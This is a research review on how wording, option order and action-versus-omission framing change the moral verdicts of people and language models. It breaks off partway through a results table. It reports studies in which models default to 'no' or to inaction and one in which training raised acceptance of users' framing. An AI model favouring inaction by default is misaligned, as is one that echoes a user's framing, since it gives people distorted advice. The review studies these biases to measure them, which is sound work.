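# How wording, option order and gain-loss framing change the moral verdicts of language models

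## What framing effects are and what they do to human moral judgment

A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by how a case is worded or presented, when the facts stay the same. Psychologists have studied these effects in people for more than four decades. Researchers have recently begun to look for them in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people now consult these chatbots about moral decisions.

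The best-known example is an epidemic problem from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Students were asked to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs. A group of 152 students read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B had a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. The sure program, A, was chosen by 72 percent. Another 155 students chose between the same two programs, described in terms of deaths instead of lives saved. They read that 400 people would die under the first program, while the second gave a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that all 600 would. Only 22 percent chose the sure program.

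A *frame* is one of several ways of putting the same case or question, such as the "saved" and "die" wordings above. More exactly, a *framing effect* is a change in the verdict caused by a change of frame while the described facts stay the same. A *frame pair* is two prompts that pose the same decision and differ in only one feature of presentation. If an experimenter changes the wording and also swaps the options, nobody can tell which one changed the answer. Tversky and Kahneman used "decision frame" for the decision-maker's own conception of the problem. An experimenter controls only the wording, but that conception also depends on the person's norms and habits.

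They explained this with prospect theory, in which people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life saved adds less value than the one before. Saving 200 people is then worth more than a third as much as saving 600, so the sure program looks better than the gamble. Each further death also adds less to the perceived loss, so 400 deaths seem more than two-thirds as bad as 600, and the gamble looks better. People also underweight moderate and high probabilities, which makes the gamble less attractive when it is framed as a gain and less alarming when it is framed as a loss. The theory applies to money and time as well as lives, so it is unclear how much the disease problem measures moral judgment in particular.

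### Equivalent descriptions and similar ones

These students violated *description invariance*, the norm that "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference" (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986, *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*). Tversky and Kahneman count two descriptions as the same problem if the decision-maker, on reflection, would see them that way. They regarded the principle as so basic that theories of rational choice usually assume it without stating it.

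Tversky and Kahneman's main illustration was a choice between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer, with the same statistics stated as either survival or mortality. Surgery killed 10 patients in 100 during or shortly after the operation, while radiation carried no immediate risk of death. Radiation was the choice of 18 percent of the 247 respondents who saw survival figures and 44 percent of the 336 who saw mortality figures. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among clinic patients. People could avoid this effect by putting every description into one standard form before choosing, such as the number of deaths, but Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people don't do this spontaneously.

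Invariance applies only to equivalent descriptions. Two descriptions are *logically equivalent* when they are true in exactly the same situations. "200 of the 600 will be saved" and "400 of the 600 will die" are equivalent if readers take the numbers as exact and not as minimums. Many pairs in the literature on moral judgment are only similar in content. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, rewrote moral dilemmas for 22 language models, in some cases replacing anonymous hostages with "your family". Most of the resulting shifts made the models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the moral rule at stake. A shift caused by the change to "your family" is not a framing effect in the strict sense, because many people think they owe more to their families than to strangers.

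Other pairs are harder to classify. In one well-known dilemma, an agent can shoot one person to save several others, and experimenters have called the agent either "Jim" or "you". Demaree-Cotton's *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (2016) reports that 53 percent of non-philosophers thought Jim had an obligation to shoot, but only 19 percent thought so when the agent was "you". Philosophers showed the opposite pattern, with 9 percent for Jim and 36 percent for "you". Demaree-Cotton doubts that this is a framing effect, because readers know things about their own motives and abilities that they do not know about Jim's. Even when two descriptions are logically equivalent, a speaker's choice between them may tell the listener something. Sher and McKenzie raise this possibility against the standard reading of framing experiments in their encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects*.

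### Saving, killing and failing to act

The disease problem involves risk, whereas the outcomes in the trolley problem are certain. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) gave participants dilemmas of this type, in which one set of people or another would die. Half of the participants read a "Kill" wording and half read a "Save" wording of the same outcomes. The wording strongly influenced their answers, and more of them agreed to act when they read the "Save" version. A sentence about saving five does not by itself mean the same as a sentence about killing one, but the two versions are equivalent because the rest of the story makes clear in both that five people will live and one will die if someone acts.

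In a second study, Petrinovich and O'Neill changed the order of the dilemmas. Order affected the answers when a series contained a single kind of dilemma, but it had no major effect in two other series. They wrote that the effects "were not always large nor did they always appear."

Other studies compare acting with not acting. Ritov and Baron (1990) asked people about vaccinating a hypothetical child when the vaccine could kill. Many were reluctant to vaccinate even when the disease was much more likely to kill the child. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) compared harmful acts with harmful omissions that had the same intentions and consequences, and participants often rated the omissions as less immoral. Psychologists call this *omission bias*, a preference for not acting, whatever outcome follows. Whether it is a framing effect depends on the material, because killing someone and letting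 someone die are different events, and many moral philosophers think the difference matters. A clean pair of framings would keep the outcomes the same and change only which one requires action. Even then, a person who thinks that acting carries special responsibility could defend a change of verdict.

Order effects on the same comparison are easier to interpret, because no moral theory makes the wrongness of an act depend on which story the reader saw first. Haidt and Baron (1996), whose results Demaree-Cotton tabulates, used a story about a man selling a car with a likely defect. The share of participants who judged the act worse than the harmful omission was 80 percent when they read about the omission first and 50 percent when they read about the act first. In a second story the figures were 66 and 39 percent.

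### Order effects in professional philosophers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that order effects were about as large in professional philosophers as in two comparison groups. The participants judged cases about harm as a means or a side effect, acts and omissions, and moral luck (identical conduct that turns out well or badly by chance).

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, designed a larger experiment to address the possible objections that the philosophers had answered quickly or had no settled view. The respondents were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Each rated two cases on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). One case was Switch, in which someone diverts a runaway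 boxcar from five people toward one. The other was either Push, in which someone shoves a hiker into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which someone uses a lever to drop a person into its path.

Switch's average rating rose from 3.2 when it came first to 4.2 when it came second, crossing the neutral midpoint of the scale. Push's rating changed little, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. People were also more likely to rate the two cases the same when Push came first (45 percent) than when Switch did (24 percent). Respondents who had just condemned Push tended to bring Switch into line with it, while those who had accepted Switch mostly still condemned Push. In novices, this order effect might reflect learning, since the first case can bring out a consideration that applies to the second. That defense is weaker for professional ethicists, who have known both cases for years.

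The same respondents then saw variants of the disease problem. On the first variant each person read, 79 percent of philosophers chose the gamble in the "die" frame and 32 percent in the "saved" frame. The figures for the other academics were 83 and 43 percent. On the second variant, with the opposite wording, answers moved toward those the first wording had favored.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether reflection would help by telling half of the respondents to consider other ways of describing each case and making them wait 15 seconds before answering. These respondents took about twice as long over the boxcar cases, but the researchers found no reduction in either the order effects or the framing effects. They also found no reduction among philosophers who reported familiarity with the cases, a stable prior opinion or expertise on the issue, though these subgroups were small enough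 that the study could have missed a modest benefit.

In 2012 the order of the cases also influenced which general principles philosophers accepted afterward, but this result did not hold up in 2015. In the 2012 study, between 46 and 62 percent endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which treats harm as a means as worse than harm as a side effect, depending on what they had read first. In 2015 the corresponding figures were 62 and 59 percent, with no detectable difference. However, only 66 philosophers in the later sample answered under conditions close to the original ones, too few for a proper comparison. The evidence that order affects verdicts on particular cases is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it affects which principles people accept.

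### How large the effects are, and where they fail to appear

McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, pooled 146 experiments from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants in total. Valence framing means describing options by either their good or their bad outcomes. In experiments that gave each frame to a different group, the average effect was d = 0.50, where d is the difference between the two groups' means divided by the standard deviation. But the literature showed signs of publication bias. Small studies with small effects were scarce, and many results clustered just past the threshold for statistical significance. After a statistical correction for the missing studies, the estimate fell to 0.22.

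If half of one group favors an option, an effect of 0.50 means that roughly 71 percent of the other group favors it, and an effect of 0.22 means roughly 60 percent. By the same conversion, the swing from 72 to 22 percent in the original disease experiment is an effect of about 1.2, which is much larger than the typical framing effect on human moral judgment.

The average mostly reflects the disease problem. The original problem and its close variants supplied 207 of the 243 effect sizes in the comparison of scenario types. McDonald and colleagues meant to exclude studies that asked only for a choice or preference, but they included this problem, which asks which program the reader would favor. Effects from the original problem averaged 0.55, and all the others, including those from the variants, averaged 0.46. A crude calculation from these figures suggests an average of roughly 0.3 for the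 36 effects from unrelated scenarios, before any correction for publication bias. Scenarios without a threat to human life showed an effect of 0.43, so framing effects are not confined to life-and-death decisions.

Demaree-Cotton's earlier survey covers only questions about what is right, wrong or obligatory, and leaves out the disease problem. Most of its entries concern order effects. Across 30 statistically significant effects, the share of people giving a particular verdict differed between frames by an average of about 20 percentage points, ranging from 4 to 40. Three of the four largest differences came from one experiment with only 25 participants in each condition.

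Framing hardly changes some moral judgments. In an experiment by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello (2008), also in that survey, 94 percent of participants found it acceptable to turn the trolley when they read that case first, compared with 78 percent when they read it after the footbridge case, in which someone pushes a man to his death to stop the trolley. In either order, 46 to 48 percent found pushing the man acceptable. Switch and Push differ similarly in the philosophers' data. Demaree-Cotton suspects that people's judgments would be more stable on everyday moral questions about which they hold strong views. This is plausible, but most of the experiments she reviews did not test such questions.

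She also takes the 20-point average to mean that a given person had a 20 percent chance of answering differently in the other frame, and infers that moral intuitions are fairly reliable. McDonald and colleagues reject this reading because a difference between two groups doesn't show how many individuals would have switched. A gap of 20 points arises if 20 percent of people switch in one direction, but also if 30 percent switch in one direction and 10 percent in the other. The gap is therefore only a minimum for the share of people whose verdict depends on the frame. Showing both frames to the same person would reveal who switches, but people remember their first answer and often notice that only the frame has changed.

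### How a language model arrives at a verdict

An experimenter can present each frame to the same language model in a separate conversation, so memory of the first answer can't influence the second, as it can with people. The experimenter can then directly measure the *flip rate*, the share of cases in which the verdict changes between two frames. However, chance affects this measurement in a different way than it does in human studies.

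A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, it computes a probability for every token that could follow the prompt and the text so far, then draws one. A moral verdict is therefore a sample from a probability distribution. If the model assigns 60 percent to "yes" and 40 percent to "no", the same prompt will sometimes produce "yes" and sometimes "no".

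A setting called *temperature* controls how randomly the next token is chosen. The model gives each token i a score z_i, and the token's probability is exp(z_i / T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens j, where T is the temperature. T = 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower values make the most probable token more likely, so a 60 to 40 split becomes about 69 to 31 at T = 0.5. Higher values bring the probabilities closer together, and the same split becomes about 55 to 45 at T = 2. At zero, the program always takes the most probable token, although commercial services do not always return identical text even then.

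A count of flips can therefore include some that the frame didn't cause. Suppose a model answers "yes" 60 percent of the time under both frames, so the frame has no effect. An answer from one frame will still differ from an answer from the other 48 percent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). A model's *noise floor* is the rate at which its answers differ when the identical prompt is repeated, and a flip rate means little without it. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the randomness but introduces a different distortion. A frame that moves the probability of "yes" from 51 to 49 percent then reverses the verdict, while one that moves it from 95 to 55 percent leaves the verdict unchanged.

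Researchers deal with this in two main ways. Sauter and Schirmer sampled at a temperature of 1 and collected 60 answers per scenario, using three question forms and two option orders, with ten repetitions of each combination. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) instead read the probabilities of the possible answers from the first token, for five models including GPT-5.2. Their method can detect small shifts without repeated trials, but it measures the model's answer before the model has written any reasoning.

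Such reasoning, which a model writes out before its answer, is called a *chain of thought*. Because each new token depends on all the text before it, the chain of thought can change the probabilities of the final verdict, and two runs that begin with different considerations may reach different verdicts. Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off for all five models, and they point to earlier findings that models reach different conclusions when allowed to elaborate first. Sauter and Schirmer also switched it off for their main results, but turning it back on as a check changed the shifts they measured only marginally.

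## Order and labels of the answer options

The simplest frame pairs keep the dilemma the same and change only the list of answers. Most moral tests of language models offer two options. The prompt describes a situation, lists the options with labels, and tells the model to reply with only a label. Wasson and colleagues, for example, labeled two wrongs "Situation 1" and "Situation 2" and asked for the number of the morally worse one.

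Researchers then turn the reply into a choice. Some use a program that searches the generated text for a label and discards replies without a clear one, including refusals. Wasson and colleagues instead took the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the first token and rescaled them to add up to 100 percent. Both methods record a label, which researchers then match to its option. A model that tends to answer "1" regardless of content will therefore seem to morally prefer whichever option has that label.

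*Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) gives an example from a test of social bias, in which a model called Laya had to choose between "poor people" and "rich people". Laya gave A a probability of 0.83 when A stood for poor people and 0.84 when the options changed places and A stood for rich people, so it chose the same letter both times but a different group.

### Separating position from label

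A *position effect* is a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list, and a *label effect* is a tendency to choose it because of the letter, number or word attached to it. Laya's answers don't show which of these influenced them, because the swap changed both the place and the letter of each group.

Four prompts can separate them. Suppose a friend with a gambling addiction is about to lose all his money, and the model must choose between freezing his account ("Freeze") and letting him gamble ("Allow"). The last two columns show the choices of two models that ignore the dilemma.

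| Prompt | Printed first | Printed second | Model that always picks the first option | Model that always picks (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (A) Freeze | (B) Allow | Freeze | Freeze |
| 2 | (A) Allow | (B) Freeze | Allow | Allow |
| 3 | (B) Freeze | (A) Allow | Freeze | Allow |
| 4 | (B) Allow | (A) Freeze | Allow | Freeze |

Each of these models chooses "Freeze" in two of the four prompts, so its habit cancels out. In this design, called *counterbalancing*, each option appears equally often in each position and under each label. Prompts 1 and 2 are enough to cancel both habits, but they don't show which one a model has. Comparing prompts 1 and 3 isolates the effect of the label, because the order of the actions stays the same. Comparing prompts 1 and 4 isolates the effect of position, because each action keeps its letter.

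Most models respond to both the dilemma and its layout. This can be described simply with log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of "Freeze" and the probability of "Allow". Let s be the model's preference for freezing, p its bias toward the first option and l its bias toward the label (A). If the three add up, the log-odds in the four prompts are s + p + l, s − p − l, s + p − l and s − p + l, and their average is s. Suppose the measured values are 2, −1, 1 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of 88, 27, 73 and 50 percent. Then s is 0.5, p is 1 and l is 0.5. Without the two biases, the model would choose "Freeze" about 62 percent of the time.

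Counterbalancing corrects the researcher's estimate, but it doesn't help a user who asks the question once, because they get the answer to only one of the four prompts.

### Oh and Demberg's test of the Moral Machine results

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-ran Takemoto's *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) and found that its design was unbalanced and that presentation had strong effects. Takemoto had given GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 7B dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes. Each dilemma had two options, labeled "Case 1" and "Case 2", that described who would die and who would live. The groups differed in features such as number, species, age, social status, fitness and gender. Takemoto estimated the models' preferences on nine such dimensions and reported that most models, like people,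 favored humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones.

Oh and Demberg repeated the experiment with Llama 2 7B on 50,000 dilemmas and got almost identical results. When they then renamed the cases "(A)" and "(B)", the model almost always chose "(B)" or gave an unusable answer, and nearly all of its apparent preferences reversed.

This was suspicious, because a model that always answers "(B)" should show no preferences in a balanced test. Oh and Demberg traced the problem to the program that generated the dilemmas. It had divided most features unevenly between the two cases. In the comparisons of larger and smaller groups, for instance, one value appeared under "Case 1" 6,256 times and under "Case 2" only 2,086 times. A model that always answered "Case 1" would seem to favor that value 75 percent of the time.

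They corrected the program and tested a wider set of models from 2023 and 2024. Two versions of OLMo, a small open model, answered "Case 2" in 99 and 96 percent of dilemmas. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B had more consistent preferences, but these differed substantially from Takemoto's results on many dimensions. GPT-4 still chose "Case 2" 59 percent of the time and "Case 1" 33 percent.

Oh and Demberg then varied the prompt for four open models, using the balanced dilemmas. The table gives the flip rate, in percent, between the original "Case 1/Case 2" prompt and each variant.

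| Change to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename the cases (A) and (B) | 53 | 38 | 36 | 20 |
| Swap the labels, keep the order of the outcomes | 65 | 10 | 39 | 37 |
| Swap the outcomes, keep the order of the labels | 52 | 78 | 43 | 19 |
| Put double bars between parts of the prompt | 25 | 12 | 28 | 11 |
| Turn the final instruction into a question | 69 | 9 | 30 | 11 |
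| Ask which case is better "for you" | 14 | 11 | 36 | 14 |
| Forbid answers that start with "I" | 87 | 6 | 34 | 12 |

Combining these changes with both sets of labels and adding one more separator style gave 16 prompts. Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer to all 16 in 12.6 percent of dilemmas, Llama 3 8B in 1.3 percent, and the other two models almost never.

Oh and Demberg's results for Mistral fit a position effect better than their own explanation, a preference for a particular label. Swapping the labels changed only 10 percent of the model's choices, while swapping the outcomes changed 78 percent. A model that usually picks the same place in the list would produce this pattern.

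Some of the flips are probably due to chance, because the models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.6. The flip rates also come without a baseline for how often answers change when the same prompt is repeated. For Llama 3.1 70B, a typographical change alone flipped 11 percent of choices, so the 19 percent for swapped outcomes may overstate the effect of order. The 78 percent for Mistral is far too high for chance alone, since two random choices between two options would differ only half the time.

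A control experiment tested whether the models could follow the task by offering one option that killed a group of people and another that spared the same people. Across the different prompts, Llama 3.1 70B chose to spare them 99 percent of the time with "Case" labels and 94 percent with letters. Llama 2 7B did so 90 percent of the time with "Case" labels but only 51 percent with letters, which is close to guessing. When (B) came before (A), as in prompts like 3 and 4 in the first table, accuracy for Llama 3.1 70B fell from 98 to 79 percent, perhaps because letters rarely appear in that order in training data. Such prompts separate the effect of position from that of the label, but they can also introduce confusion.

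Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier findings about models' moral preferences cannot stand. Because the dilemmas were unbalanced, models' tendency to choose certain labels looked like a moral preference, and trivial changes to the prompt altered the choices even after they corrected the dilemmas. This is strong evidence against Takemoto's estimates, especially for Llama 2 7B, but weaker evidence against moral testing in general, because they re-ran only one study and did not try the prompt variants on GPT-4.

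They also infer that the models cannot reason about moral dilemmas, but the data don't support so strong a conclusion. When two groups differed only in species, swapping the outcomes changed Llama 3.1 70B's choice in 4 percent of dilemmas. When they differed only in gender, the figure was 76 percent. Many people would see no moral reason to prefer saving one gender over the other. A model without such a preference still has to pick one of the two cases, and its choice may then depend on the order.

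### Averaging over question forms

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues had already tried to account for these problems before Oh and Demberg's study. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), they counterbalanced the questions in MoralChoice, a survey of 687 scenarios with a clearly better action and 680 ambiguous ones. They asked 28 models about each scenario in three ways. The model had to answer "A" or "B", repeat the preferred action word for word, or say "yes" or "no" to whether it preferred one action over the other. They asked each version with the actions in both orders, which made six question forms.

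For each form, Scherrer and colleagues sampled five or ten answers and calculated how often the model chose each action. They then averaged the six results with equal weight:

P(action) = (1/6) × [P(action | form 1) + … + P(action | form 6)]

This average estimates the model's *stance*, or how far it favors one course over the other across many equivalent question forms. Scherrer and colleagues called it a belief encoded in the model. They acknowledge that weighting the forms equally was a choice. A different mix of forms could give a different result. The yes-or-no form also has biases, including position effects, which *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates from bias toward the answer word itself.

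An average of 50 percent can mean that the model is undecided in every form of the question, or that it always chooses one action in three forms and the other action in the remaining three. To separate these cases, Scherrer and colleagues added a consistency score, which is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Three small OpenAI models from that period were confident within each form but changed their answers between forms, partly because of option order. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 had clear and often matching preferences even in ambiguous scenarios. For example, both favored refusing to help a terminally ill mother die.

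Averaging can also create a pattern that no single set of answers contains. Wasson and colleagues asked five models to compare violations of seven moral principles, such as loyalty and physical care, at six levels of severity. Reversing the order of the two situations changed the ranking of principles, or whether a ranking existed, in 26 of 30 sets. One reversed comparison out of 21 can change a ranking, so this doesn't mean that most verdicts flipped. When the researchers averaged over both orders and all six levels, four of the five models appeared to have stable and nearly identical rankings. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1, the averaged ranking didn't match the ranking from any individual set.

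### Swapped patients in kidney allocation

Order matters less when the options differ in ways that models weigh consistently. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, asked nine models which of two patients should receive a single kidney. The patients in each of the 14 pairs differed in age, alcohol consumption, number of dependents or some combination of these. As a robustness check, the researchers described Patient B before Patient A.

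Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash preferred the same patients as before in all 14 cases. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each changed their preference in one case, and DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B each did so in two. Gemini 1.5 Pro changed in three cases and Claude 3.5 Haiku in five. All the changes occurred in cases where the patients had different numbers of dependents. The models generally favored younger patients and lighter drinkers, as most people did, but they disagreed about whether dependents should count for or against a patient.

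With only 14 cases, one changed preference moves the flip rate by 7 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. A model that passes this test may also still be sensitive to other changes. Gemini 2.0 Flash kept its preferences when the researchers swapped the patients, but changed them in 43 percent of cases when the cases came in a different order.

### Stable answers and sound judgment

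A model that always chose to let the larger group die would have a flip rate of zero, so stability under reordering is not enough to show good moral judgment. A recent training experiment suggests that one can improve while the other gets worse.

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model, to argue about 156 dilemmas from classic novels. For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments from an assigned ethical viewpoint, such as utilitarianism. It then judged every pair of its arguments in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Arguments that won more comparisons earned a higher reward, so the training encouraged the kind of argument the model itself preferred.

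On ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios, reversing the options changed the original model's verdict in 14.3 percent of cases and the trained model's in 6.6 percent. Some of this drop may come from less random variation, because the researchers sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7 and the trained model was more decisive.

Other measures did not improve. On 1,391 posts from people seeking advice, the share of replies that accepted the poster's framing rose from 5.2 to 7.5 percent. The model's tendency to side with whichever party told the story barely changed (45.3 to 44.0 percent). Its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5 to 53.4 percent.

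The rise in framing acceptance is less certain than it looks, because the model scored its own replies. When a larger Gemma model scored them, the rate also rose, but from 54.3 to 58.6 percent, so the two judges gave very different estimates of how common the problem was. The measures of siding with the narrator and understanding fables needed no such judge, so they are firmer evidence that the model's judgment had not improved along with its stability.

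The contrast was sharper when De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues simply gave the untrained model four example questions and answers, chosen to discourage order effects in one test and flattery in the other. The flip rate fell to 2.1 percent, lower than after training, while framing acceptance rose to 29 percent by the model's own scoring. Training also improved stability on only one kind of task. When the trained model judged pairs of arguments written by people, its preference changed with their order in 38.5 percent of pairs, up from 29.9 percent before training.

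The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts takes the easiest premise, often the one in the user's prompt, but they have not tested this directly. They trained only one size of model, although two variants of the training both produced stable verdicts and greater acceptance of framing.

### Why models prefer certain positions

Research on multiple-choice tests repeatedly gives two explanations for why models favor certain options, which *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) calls token-level bias and positional bias. A model may favor "A" because that token is more common in English text than "D", or favor the last option because it is the most recent text before the answer. Neither can fully explain the preferences, because they differ between models. In the four-option tests of *SCOPE* (2025), ChatGPT and Llama models most often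 chose the first option, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to choose the last.

Labels can also weaken a preference for the first position. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) asked models to write multiple-choice questions and recorded where they put the correct answer. Llama models favored A, while Qwen3 and DeepSeek models favored B. Without the letters, the correct answers shifted toward the first position. This suggests that letters and positions have separate influences, although writing questions is a different task from answering them.

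Training on human feedback may add to the problem. It often uses a reward model, which scores answers so that the language model can learn to produce higher-scoring ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found position bias in strong reward models and warns that they could pass it on. Worked examples in the prompt can also increase position bias. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the correct answer to factual questions at each position from A to D. The accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, varied by 15 percentage points between positions, and by 57 points when the prompt included five worked examples.

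Position effects were generally smaller in larger models and in models that reasoned before answering. Asking Qwen3-1.7B to think step by step reduced its gap from 15 to 5 points, and models designed for extended reasoning showed almost no position effect in English. The improvement did not fully carry over to other languages. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 4 points in English and 21 in Chinese.

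Tests on factual questions with one correct answer may understate order effects in moral dilemmas. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked recent models to compare a research design with a version containing a deliberate flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the most visible position effects, though it usually identified the flaw even in comparisons where it chose correctly in only one order. In comparisons they got right in both orders, several models still reported less confidence and reasoned at greater length when the original design came second.

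Option order seems to matter most when the options are close. Before training, Gemma-4 4B changed its verdict with option order in 14.3 percent of ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios and 1.2 percent of clear ones. The larger Gemma model in the same study changed its preference with order in 16.6 percent of argument pairs that people rated as nearly equal, and in 2.6 percent of pairs where people had the strongest preference.

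Changing a model's architecture can remove the effect of option order. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* tested several models that select from a fixed set of options. One of them, Von, has an attention mechanism (the part that relates pieces of the input to each other) that ignores the order of the options. Von's flip rate was zero in every category of the social-bias test, compared with 22 to 33 percent for Laya.

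## Action and omission versions of the same dilemma

Another kind of frame pair keeps a dilemma's two outcomes the same but switches which one requires someone to act. A model whose verdicts depend only on the outcomes should recommend acting in one version and not acting in the other.

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built a set of test questions, called OMIT, from paired action and omission versions of the same dilemma. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer that is now suffering in the road, and a friend in the car knows how to euthanize it humanely. In the action frame, the friend waits for instructions, and the question is "Will you have your friend euthanize the deer?" In the omission frame, the friend is about to euthanize the deer, and the question is whether the driver will stop the friend. Answering "no" leaves the deer suffering in the action frame but lets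 it die quickly in the omission frame.

| Action frame, omission frame | What happens to the deer | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, no (Y,N) | It dies quickly in both | Consistent, for euthanasia |
| No, yes (N,Y) | It goes on suffering in both | Consistent, against euthanasia |
| No, no (N,N) | It suffers in the first and dies in the second | Omission bias |
| Yes, yes (Y,Y) | It dies in the first and suffers in the second | Action bias |

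A consistent model has to answer "yes" in one frame and "no" in the other. A single question can't reveal omission bias, because a "no" to the first question could reflect either opposition to euthanasia or a preference for not acting.

### Cheung, Maier and Lieder's four studies

Lee and colleagues took this design from *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), which compared chatbots with people to find out whether chatbots share omission bias. *Action and inaction in moral judgments and decisions* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) had already replicated one of Spranca, Minsk and Baron's experiments on this bias with 313 participants.

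Their first study gave 22 dilemmas to a representative US sample of 285 people and to four models: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. Dolan (2025) explains in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that nine of the dilemmas were collective action problems, such as whether to save water during a drought. The other 13 set the benefits of an act against a moral rule, in situations such as medically assisted suicide or reporting unethical practices. The models were more altruistic than people in the collective action problems. In the other 13 dilemmas, they usually endorsed inaction, and more often than people did. According to Dolan, they preferred inaction whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule.

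404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 percent of the time when it meant doing nothing, a difference that altruism alone can't explain.

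For the second study, Cheung and colleagues preregistered their plan, reworded the dilemmas and recruited 474 new participants. The omission bias appeared again, along with a *yes-no bias*, a tendency to give the same answer, yes or no, to a question and its reversed version. Most of the models leaned toward "no". 404 Media illustrates this with someone who is on an important call when a roommate has a serious problem. A model with this bias answers "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on the call instead of helping, so its advice depends on how the user words the question.

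People did not show this bias, and not all models did. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, which reports a second sample of 490 people, identifies GPT-4o as the one model that did not.

The third study, also preregistered, had 491 participants and used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts, many from a forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Both biases appeared in the models again. According to 404 Media, reversing the question produced an average gap of 4.6 percentage points in people, compared with 9.8 to 33.7 points in the four models.

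In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. One was trained only to predict text, another was also trained as a chatbot, and the third, called Centaur, was further trained on data from psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chatbot version showed strong omission and yes-no biases, while the other two did not.

This suggests that chatbot training is a source of the bias, which Cheung and colleagues consider likely. But the comparison covers only one model family and doesn't identify which part of the training was responsible. The text-prediction version is also hard to use as a baseline because it hasn't been trained to follow instructions. If its answers were close to random, it would show little bias of any kind.

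### Results for 13 models in OMIT

Lee and colleagues wanted a larger and more varied test than 13 dilemmas. They started with 680 ambiguous scenarios from MoralChoice, the survey by Scherrer and colleagues, and had GPT-5 rewrite them as pairs, 657 of which were usable.

They then used GPT-4.1 mini to find the most contested pairs. The model answered each pair five times, once each as a utilitarian, a Kantian deontologist, a virtue ethicist, a care ethicist and a contractualist. The researchers kept the 218 pairs in which at least one persona favored one outcome in both frames and another favored the opposite outcome in both.

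The tested models received no persona and had to answer "yes" or "no" without writing any reasoning. The main test covered eight models, and a supplementary test added Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek Chat, GPT-4o, Grok 4.3 and GLM-4.6. The table shows the percentage of pairs with each result.

| Model | "No" to both (omission bias) | "Yes" to both (action bias) | Same outcome in both |
|---|---|---|---|
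| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0 | 0.9 | 44.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1 | 5.0 | 45.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0 | 2.3 | 52.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8 | 4.6 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4 | 8.4 | 64.2 |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2 | 2.3 | 72.5 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0 | 1.8 | 76.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9 | 0.5 | 81.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5 | 1.4 | 82.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 4.6 | 84.4 |
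| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3 | 22.7 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o | 6.0 | 8.7 | 85.3 |

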